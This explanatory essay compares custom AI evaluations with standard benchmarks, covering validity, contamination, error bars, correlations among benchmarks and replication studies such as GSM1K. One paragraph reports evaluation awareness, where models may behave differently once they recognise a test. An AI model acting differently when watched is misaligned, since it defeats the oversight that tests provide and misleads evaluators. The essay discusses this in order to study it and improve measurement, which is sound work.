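# Custom evaluations or standard benchmarks: which teaches more about how an AI model behaves

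## What standard benchmarks and custom evaluations are

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the model's responses. Developers run evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, companies run them to choose between models, and governments and independent testers run them to judge what harm a model could do. Many evaluations are standard benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Many parties run them on many models. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. A custom evaluation is a test that an evaluator designs for one question, one model or one use. Evaluators rarely have time for everything, so building a custom evaluation usually means running fewer existing ones.

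Suppose an insurance company has an assistant that answers customers' questions about their policies. A developer releases a new model, and the company's testers have two weeks to decide whether to switch. They could run ten standard benchmarks on the old and new models. They could collect real customer questions, write out the correct answers and see how each model does. Or they could spend a few days on exploration, which means talking to the new model in an open-ended way, without a fixed test or score, to find out what is worth measuring. The 2025 evaluation guidebook by Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face, recommends starting with such informal "vibe checks" because they take few resources and turn up odd cases. It also warns that people who do them tend to find what they were looking for.

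### Between running a benchmark and building a test

The testers' easiest option is to run a benchmark as it is, say MMLU on both models. With a little more work, they can keep the benchmark's tasks but re-grade the answers, or read the logs, the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test. This extra work can change what they conclude about a model. Open Evals found that Meta's Llama 3.1 models gave correct answers to a set of hard mathematics problems but still scored badly on a public leaderboard, because they had overfitted to another benchmark's answer format and did not use the one this test required.

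Some evaluators go further and write new items for an existing benchmark, but keep its format and scoring. GSM1K does this for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. It contains about a thousand new problems, written to check which models had already been trained on the old ones.

At the far end, evaluators build a new test. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, built one to find out whether language models help people plan a biological attack. It assigned teams to the task and allotted up to 3,600 hours of participants' time, according to an explainer by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The result depends on what people manage to do with the model, so a list of questions could not have measured it. Open-world evaluations, which are one-off tests in real settings, also belong at this end.

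A test is standard when people other than its developers run it. One example is BBQ, which measures how far a model relies on social stereotypes and which anyone can now use. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that BBQ's eight developers spent about two person-years of work on it over six months.

### Four kinds of insight

An evaluator may want to know which model is better (order), how well a model does or how often it does something in the case that matters (level), what goes wrong (failures), and why it goes wrong (causes).

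For the insurance testers, order means whether the new model beats the old one. Level might be the share of customer questions a model answers correctly, and if the better model reaches only 80%, the company may well refuse to use either. A failure would be a reply that cites an exclusion the policy doesn't contain. The cause might be in the model, if it loses track of long documents, or outside it, if the company's search tool supplied the wrong page. The testers can't fix the failure without knowing which of these happened.

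An evaluation can teach testers a lot about one thing and nothing about another. If the new model leads on ten benchmarks, that is decent evidence of how it ranks against other models, but no evidence about whether it invents exclusions. Twenty transcripts containing two invented exclusions show that the model does invent them, but not how it ranks. Which approach gives more insight therefore depends on the kind of insight the testers want.

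Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this problem with BBQ, a benchmark that scores bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Some of the company's models scored 0, and staff took this for progress until a colleague asked whether the models were answering the questions. They weren't. The score was calculated correctly, but the failure was visible only in the models' answers.

### What can spoil a test

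Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, and 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence of it. The experts looked at how the ability a benchmark is meant to measure connects to its task and scoring. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, so it uses word problems and counts exact matches with the right answer. A mismatch can be easy to miss. AIME, a school mathematics exam that evaluators often reuse, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle, and a good score is poor evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers.

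Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Open Evals advises people to assume that any dataset on the public internet is contaminated. The usual defence is a held-out set, items that the evaluator keeps private so that models cannot have trained on them. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, now offers developers a programme of this kind, with blind test data in a sealed environment. Saturation means that scores are so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates models. In 2023, models did badly on a popular test that involved finding one stray fact in a long, unrelated text, but by 2025 they had nearly solved it.

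Results also depend on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance. Testing all models under the same conditions makes their scores comparable but can put one of them at a disadvantage. Stanford's HELM project, which runs the same tests on many developers' models, prompted them all the same way, without the text format Anthropic had used to train Claude. Anthropic complained that this gave a misleading impression of the model.

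Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for propensity evaluations, which test what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it can skew results in either direction, because a model may behave well after noticing the test, or badly after noticing that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. How much such remarks matter is unsettled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that they have little effect on what reasoning models do next. A model may also notice a test without saying so.

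When an answer has no single correct wording, evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The insurance testers might ask one whether each reply agrees with the policy. Judges are cheap, but Open Evals reports that they favour longer answers and their own output, and are poor at spotting replies that are almost right. A judge could therefore miss an invented exclusion in an otherwise sound reply. Before relying on a judge, the testers would have to grade a sample by hand and compare the results. According to the guidebook, 50 well-chosen examples can be enough.

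### How much a score can settle

A score is an estimate. With other questions drawn from the same pool, the model would have scored a little differently, and the standard error measures by how much. For items that a model gets either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items. At 80% correct on 100 items this comes to √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4.0 percentage points. On 1,000 items it is about 1.3 points. Ten times as many questions shrink the error only by a factor of about three.

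An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should cover the true value about 95% of the time. Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. If the models answered different items, this is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors. If they answered the same items, it is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B), where r is the correlation between their item scores. This second value is usually smaller, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The table shows the calculation for two models that score near 80%, assuming r is 0.5.

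| | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 95% interval around 80% | 72% to 88% | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| Smallest significant gap, different items | 11.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Smallest significant gap, same items | 7.8 points | 2.5 points |
| True gap that the test detects four times in five, same items | 11.2 points | 3.5 points |

If the new model really is 5 points better on insurance questions, a custom test of 100 items will detect the gap about one time in four, while a test of 1,000 items will nearly always detect it. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point gap four times in five. That example assumes smoother scores than right-or-wrong answers give. Under the table's assumptions, the same formula gives about 1,400 questions.

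The figures in the column for 100 items are approximate. Bowyer and colleagues, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), argue that the usual intervals are unreliable below a few hundred items, and recommend Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical ones. Related questions add more uncertainty. If the insurance testers write ten questions on each of ten policies, they have the equivalent of between ten and 100 independent observations. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. Adding items also doesn't remove an error that affects all of them. Anthropic, for example, saw MMLU accuracy change by about 5% when it changed only the formatting of the answer options.

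Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

Finding a common fault takes far fewer test items than ranking two close models, so a small test can be very good at exposing such a fault even if it is nearly useless for ranking. If a model invents an exclusion in 5% of its replies, 100 independent questions have a more than 99% chance of revealing at least one case, provided that somebody reads the replies.

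### The case for building and the case for reuse

One argument for the insurance testers building their own evaluation is that it can fit their question. The company wants to know how often the model misstates a policy, and no public benchmark contains its policies or its customers. CSET says custom risk evaluations "provide information that fixed benchmarks cannot", and the same is true for more ordinary uses. Another argument is that no model has seen a new test. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to prefer new datasets to reused ones partly for this reason, and partly because makers who reuse a dataset don't get to choose the task and metric.

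Builders also learn from making the evaluation. To write an answer key, they must decide whether a reply that omits the deductible counts as correct, and they may find that they disagree. Open Evals recommends planning several rounds of annotation, since the instructions will be more ambiguous than their writers think. I expect most builders would recognise this, but there is little evidence for it.

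The best available example is the colleague who noticed that Anthropic's BBQ score was uninformative. This colleague had helped develop BBQ and knew which control to ask for. That is one anecdote, and the colleague's knowledge was more about the test than about the model.

A score on a public benchmark can be compared with those of dozens of other models, while a score of 81% on a home-made test has no such comparison. Published scores also help testers detect faults. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers to check their early results against published scores, because a provider may serve a model in a degraded state. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. With only a new test, the insurance team could not tell a weak model from a faulty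 set-up.

Other people have also had time to find mistakes in a public benchmark. MMLU contained wrong answer keys and questions that referred to missing documents, and researchers released a cleaned version, MMLU-Redux, in 2024. Some mistakes still go unnoticed for a while, as Anthropic discovered when it found bugs in a widely shared version of BBQ. A test that is ten days old has mistakes too, but nobody has looked for them yet.

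The strongest argument for standard benchmarks is that they can save time. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim, but suggests that they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Even reusing a benchmark can be slow. One of Anthropic's best engineers needed an uninterrupted week to get BBQ working, which is half the time the insurance team has. Building BBQ took about a hundred times as long. The team could instead write 100 questions of its own in a few days, but the results would have the wide margins shown in the table, and the team would have less time for reading logs and for exploration.

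Much of the disagreement is about how closely a model's results on one test follow its results on others. If the model that leads on public benchmarks nearly always leads on insurance questions too, testers will learn little about how the models rank by writing their own questions, and can focus instead on how well the models perform and where they fail. If the rankings often differ, ten more public benchmarks could leave the testers confidently choosing the wrong model.

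## How much one more benchmark adds

Several research groups have compared many models' scores on many benchmarks to measure how closely results on one test follow results on others. They usually find that a single factor accounts for half or more of the differences between models, so a model that beats another on one benchmark tends to beat it on the rest. A tester who only wants to know which model is better therefore learns much less from the tenth benchmark than from the first.

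### From a table of scores to a general factor

The table, or score matrix, has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate. They then run a principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The next component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. A component's share is its variance divided by the total variance. If all the benchmarks have positive weights in the first component, researchers read it as general capability, because a better score on any benchmark raises it.

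The share depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If b benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (b − 1) × r)/b

For 12 benchmarks and an r of 0.675, this gives 70%. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in 26 chat models, across 12 capability benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.675. In 27 base models, which have had no chat training, the share was 78.3%. Even with shares this high, one benchmark can't replace the others, because two benchmarks that correlate at 0.675 rank only about three in four pairs of models in the same order.

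Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got a similar result from 77 base models. Their first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the top three explained about 97%. The first reflected general capability, the second mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. They could also use simple benchmarks and the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps.

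One earlier study found a single factor and another found three. The *ADELE technical blog* takes this disagreement as a sign that the method's preconditions were not met. One precondition is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for humans.

Newer data show a weaker general factor. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the first component captures about half the variance. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise, but it has a recognisable pattern. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude.

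In a separate analysis of about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. It was about 0.79 for pairs in the same field, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. For comparison, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) puts the average correlation between tests of human cognitive abilities at 0.45 to 0.50.

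The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) expresses the general factor as a single number. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, using models tested on several of them to estimate which benchmarks are harder. It can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For each benchmark, Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped curve that converts an ECI value into an expected score. The index's correlation with individual benchmarks ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some of this correlation is built in because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

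### Safety benchmarks that did not follow capability

Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They used each model's position on the first component as its capability score, then correlated that score with the model's rank on each safety benchmark. The table gives some of their results for chat models. A higher safety benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

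| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, answer stated in the text | Reading correctly despite a stereotype | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes about social groups | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
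| BBQ, answer not stated | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

A strong negative correlation with capability makes a result as predictable as a strong positive one. A tester who knows that a model is very capable can guess that it will do well on ETHICS and badly on WMDP. Testers learned the most beyond capability from benchmarks with correlations nearer zero, such as CrowS-Pairs and the jailbreak benchmarks. But a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation is little evidence of quality.

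A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to where it would fall. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests what a model knows, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it tends to do. The researchers say even this distinction needs checking against data each time.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On MMLU, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, whereas the calibration error separates them. Testers who had already run MMLU and recorded the models' confidence could get this extra information by calculating the calibration error, without asking new questions.

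### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

If scores are so closely related, testers may be able to calculate some of them instead of running the benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, estimates each missing score as

predicted score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + two-factor correction

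It first stretches the percentage scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together, and afterward converts the result back to percentages. Using more than two factors made the predictions worse.

To test the method, the researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, while guessing each benchmark's average was off by about 10. The prediction requires no new testing, but for a model that scores near 80%, it is only about as accurate as a test of 35 randomly drawn questions. Some of the error comes from the published scores themselves, since changing the testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points.

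In a stricter test, the researchers predicted the scores of 27 models, using only each model's known scores and data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the prediction error, because the known scores count as errors of zero.

Running the best five benchmarks brought the error down to 3.9 points. These were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. The researchers chose them using the same table whose scores they then predicted, so the set may work less well on later models. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the method's error in the hidden-score test was 4.4 points. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tackles the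 same problem with a general model for filling gaps in tables.

The paper found that the typical benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match among the others, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because some pairs shared only five models. If every pair shared only five, the best match out of 132 unrelated benchmarks would typically reach 0.97 by chance. In one example from the paper, GDPval, a test of professional work, correlated at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of search agents, based on five frontier models. The hidden-score tests are much better evidence. The benchmark least correlated with its closest match, at 0.62, was a safety suite, which fits the results of Ren and colleagues.

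### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves over

Suppose the insurance testers write 100 questions of their own and try them on many models, and the scores correlate at 0.9 with those predicted from known benchmarks. The square of 0.9 is 0.81, so the predictions explain 81% of the variance in the new scores and leave 19% unexplained.

Part of the unexplained 19% is noise. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their variance is 225, of which about 43 is unexplained. A 100-question test has a standard error of about 4 points, so about 16 of the 43 comes from which questions the testers happened to write. That leaves 27, or 12% of the total variance, as real differences that the known scores don't explain. Other sources of error would shrink this further. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and argue that leaderboard scores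 contain substantial measurement noise.

Still, 12% of the variance here is a standard deviation of about 5 points, which could easily decide between two good models. The company is also choosing only among the two or three strongest models, which are close together in general capability. The table shows what happens if the models under consideration differ only a quarter as much in the part that known scores predict, while everything else stays the same.

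| | All models | Close competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread that known scores predict (standard deviation) | 13.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Remaining spread | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Correlation with the prediction | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Unexplained variance | 19% | 79% |
| Noise from 100 questions, as a share of all variance | 7% | 30% |
| Pairs of models in the predicted order | 86% | 65% |

Known scores can therefore predict results very well across the whole field but poorly among the models the testers are choosing between. Real competitors may differ by more or less than this, but the direction of the effect is well established. Epoch AI warns that including models released years apart raises correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. Its data on one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

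BenchPress's predictions are also less reliable for identifying the best models. The completed table put 84% of all pairs of models in the right order on a benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least 5 points apart. But when Zeng and Papailiopoulos used predictions to pick the top tenth of models on each benchmark, they typically found only 72% of the right ones. Saturation will make the top models harder to identify. Their selection procedure picked GPQA Diamond first, whichever goal they set, yet Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as clearly saturated.

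### Shorter benchmarks

Testers can also save effort by running only part of a benchmark. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated models' scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions from 100 of them, with an average error of less than 2 points. A tester who drew questions at random would need nearly 300 to match that accuracy for a model that scores around 80%.

The method starts from records of which models answered which questions correctly. From these, the researchers fit a model from educational testing, item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer is

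P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−α·θ + β))

The researchers group questions that call on similar abilities and are similarly difficult, keep the most typical question from each group, and weight it by the group's size. The new model answers only these questions. The researchers can also use its answers to estimate its abilities and predict how it would have done on the other questions.

Several successors work in a similar way. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, MetaBench (2025) keeps 3% of the questions in six benchmarks, EssenceBench (2026) shrinks benchmarks by a factor of up to 20, and DISCO (2026) keeps the questions on which models disagree most.

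Shortening a benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 mostly saves computing. A full run of the HELM suite required more than 4,000 GPU hours or $10,000 in fees. But Anthropic's engineer needed a week to get BBQ working, and a shortened BBQ would have taken nearly as long. Skipping whole benchmarks and predicting their scores would save more of the insurance testers' own time.

Shortening a benchmark also makes rare failures harder to find. If a fault affects one answer in a thousand, a full run of MMLU would contain about 14 cases, while 100 questions would have about a one in ten chance of containing any. The selected questions can also be a poor sample for a new model, for example when it is specialised and its pattern of right and wrong answers differs from that of earlier models.

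A newly written test usually can't benefit from these methods. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) notes that earlier methods for testing with fewer questions need other models' results on a common set of questions, which a ten-day-old test doesn't have. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention one exception, Scales++ (2025), which chooses questions without earlier results and cuts costs 18-fold with an average error of 2.9%.

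### Checking whether a new test measures something new

Whether a custom test will follow the general factor depends partly on why the factor exists. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability affects performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a stronger model will probably be better at insurance questions too. It also describes a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Scores on a task that no developer had trained for might then not rise with the rest. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

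An uncontaminated test of something unusual would help settle the question, but outsiders don't know what models saw in training. New tests can at least find weak spots quickly. Epoch AI staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked AI systems at which step of the instructions each part first appears. The top models got about 40% right. That score shows how well they do on this task, but not whether models would rank differently on this test than on others.

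To find out, the builder has to run the new test on other models with known scores and calculate the correlation. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety evaluation report this correlation. A precise estimate takes more than a handful of models. With ten, an observed correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.98, and with 26 the interval is still 0.79 to 0.95. The insurance testers have only two candidates, so they would need to run their questions on perhaps a dozen models they don't intend to buy, and grade all the answers.

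If a company built its test to learn how often a new model misstates a policy, a high correlation with other benchmarks would not make the test redundant, so the company may reasonably decide not to check for one. The ECI's curves give expected scores only for benchmarks already run on other models, so the company would still have to measure the new model's error rate and read the wrong answers to see what they have in common.

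## Fresh questions for an old test

The most direct way to find out what new questions add to a standard benchmark is to write some that test the same ability, then run the same models on both. In most cases where evaluators have done this, models scored lower on the new questions but their ranking hardly changed. Evaluators therefore learned mainly about how well the models perform and about overfitting, where a model does better on a benchmark than on equivalent questions because its training or tuning favoured that benchmark.

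### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in which a model has to name the object shown. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on it for almost ten years, and the models might have come to fit its particular images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by rebuilding the test set. They took new photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had, from a similar period. Crowdworkers checked the labels under the original instructions, and the researchers drew 10,000 images from those that passed.

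Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. But a model's old score predicted its new one very well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old images would score about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scored 70% would score about 58%. On the new images, the fourth-best model moved up to first and the best dropped to third, but both scored 72.2%. AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, ranked 64th on both tests.

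Chance could not explain the drop, because a score on 10,000 images is accurate to within about one point. The newest models tended to lose slightly less than the older ones. They should have lost the most if tuning on the old images had inflated the scores, since their makers had the most earlier results to build on. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, even though they had copied the original procedure closely. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

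This is a problem for anyone who builds a test to measure a model's absolute performance. If a model scores 81% on the questions from the insurance testers in the earlier example, a second team with the same instructions could easily write a set on which it scores 70%. The two teams would probably still agree on which of two models is better.

### GSM1K

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, has been public since 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) examined how much this had inflated models' scores. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1K.

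Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that took that many. The writers could use only basic arithmetic and no language models. Reviewers checked the problems, and then other people solved them without seeing the answers. The researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's, which cut the set from 2,108 to 1,419. A quality audit left 1,375. The researchers removed another 170 to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

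This matching matters because, as the ImageNet result shows, a drop in scores could mean that the new problems are harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked 19 people to pick out the one GSM1K problem in a set of five. They were right 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1K problems in 15 minutes, so the new ones may have been slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8K or trained only on older data did about equally well on both tests.

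The largest drop was 8 points. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1K | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | −3.5 |
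| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |

Of the 63 models, 17 scored lower on the new problems by a statistically significant amount. Scores fell for almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and of the Mistral models, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The scores of the frontier models of the time barely changed. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the problems made little difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

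The order of the models changed little. Among the 28 that scored above 70% on GSM8K, about nine in ten pairs were in the same order on both tests, and the same seven models were at the top. One exception was Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, which was about three points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash on GSM8K but eight points behind on GSM1K. The new problems would have helped someone choose between these two models a great deal, but would have added almost nothing to a choice between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

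GSM1K was less informative about why a model had overfitted. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, as a sign that it had seen the test. This had a correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop in score, so memorisation probably accounts for some of it. But Math-Shepherd's score fell a long way, although it didn't assign the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models' scores hardly fell, although their public training data included a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also overfit a model without showing it any test items, for example by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever version scores highest.

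The drops for single models also depended on the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct fell by 6.2 points with the standard prompt and 2.3 with a second. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by half a point with the standard prompt and 3.5 points with the second. DeepSeekMath 7B scored 3.1 points higher on the new problems than on the old ones with the standard prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the second. Its GSM8K score was 18.7% with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the second, so the 3.1-point gain is weak evidence about its mathematical ability. The pattern across model families was similar with both prompts and is better evidence than any single drop.

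Scale AI paid its annotators about $180,000, or roughly $150 per finished problem. At $20 to $25 an hour, that is 7,200 to 9,000 hours of work, including the quality checks and the comparisons with GSM8K. The insurance testers could not afford anything like this, but they could copy the step in which a second person answers each question without seeing the key. That step removed a third of the problems Scale AI's writers had produced.

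### New numbers in old problems

Varying old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test, then ran these on 25 models. A model's score could differ by 12 points or more between versions, and 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on the average new version. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not reason in a formal sense.

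Critics replied that chance alone would produce much of this variation, since a score near 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Scores on the original problems were also imprecise, because they came from a single set of 100. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, re-analyzed the results for each model separately. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. When the critics combined the results for one model from each family, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

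The critics had only total scores, so they could not compare results problem by problem, which would have made small drops easier to detect. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) used a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty and found a significant effect in 8 of 20 models. It also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several models.

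One template shows how this could happen. The original problem had 62 toys, but the template picked a total between 100 and 500. The critics estimated that arithmetic slips with the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5 Mini's score on this template by 4.5 points. Its score on the whole test fell by 5.9 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they kept their numbers close to the originals and within the range where models calculate accurately. Even so, the makers of GSM1K had a better safeguard, because they discarded problems until the answers matched in size.

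Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported a much larger effect when they added remarks that should make no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185, when the right answer is 190. Every model did worse with the added remarks. Phi-3 Mini had the largest drop, at over 65%, and GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. These drops are far too large to be chance, and the statistical critics agreed that they were significant.

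Lower scores on fresh questions may still reflect the questions more than the models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions for this experiment, so a language model wrote 945 new ones in the same style. The models' scores fell about as far as in the original paper. A second language model then checked whether each added remark was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. Many of the others could reasonably change the answer, such as a remark that three of a player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points each instead of three.

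On the questions that passed the check, the models lost at most two points, which is within the margin of error. One of these models was the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out, so the improvement could not have come from using a newer model. The check may have removed some fair but difficult questions along with the ambiguous ones, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. But a second checker kept about a third of the questions, and the models again showed no significant drop.

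If the insurance testers had written these questions, they might have reported that a model can't ignore irrelevant details, even though a careful customer service agent would have hesitated too. They would probably have noticed this if they had read a few dozen wrong answers before interpreting the score. Generating more versions would not have helped, because 5,000 questions from 100 templates contain only 100 different problems.

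### Questions generated from documents

Evaluators can now have a language model write the whole test. *YourBench* (2025) describes a Hugging Face tool that generates questions from a user's documents. McConnon reports in an IBM article, *AI’s new benchmark rule*, that the developers used the tool to recreate seven subject areas of MMLU for less than $15 in total computing costs. Models ranked in the same order on the new questions as on the originals.

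The price is remarkably low compared with the $180,000 for GSM1K, but ranking models in the same order is a fairly easy test to pass, because the general factor means that even mediocre questions will often rank a varied group of models correctly. The insurance testers could put their policies into such a tool and have hundreds of questions the same day. But if the tool misread an exclusion, its answer key would mark correct replies as wrong. This might leave the ranking intact but ruin the estimate of how often a model misstates a policy. Marina Danilevsky, a scientist at IBM, which has a similar tool, cautions in the article that success on MMLU subjects does not mean the method will work on other material.

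### Tasks that familiar patterns get wrong

New questions can also help show why a model answers as it does, if they are written so that two explanations predict different answers. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, using constructed languages to test the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns in text, such as which words tend to occur together. They described languages with rare or unknown features and gave the models no examples. A model that relied on familiar patterns would tend to get these tasks wrong.

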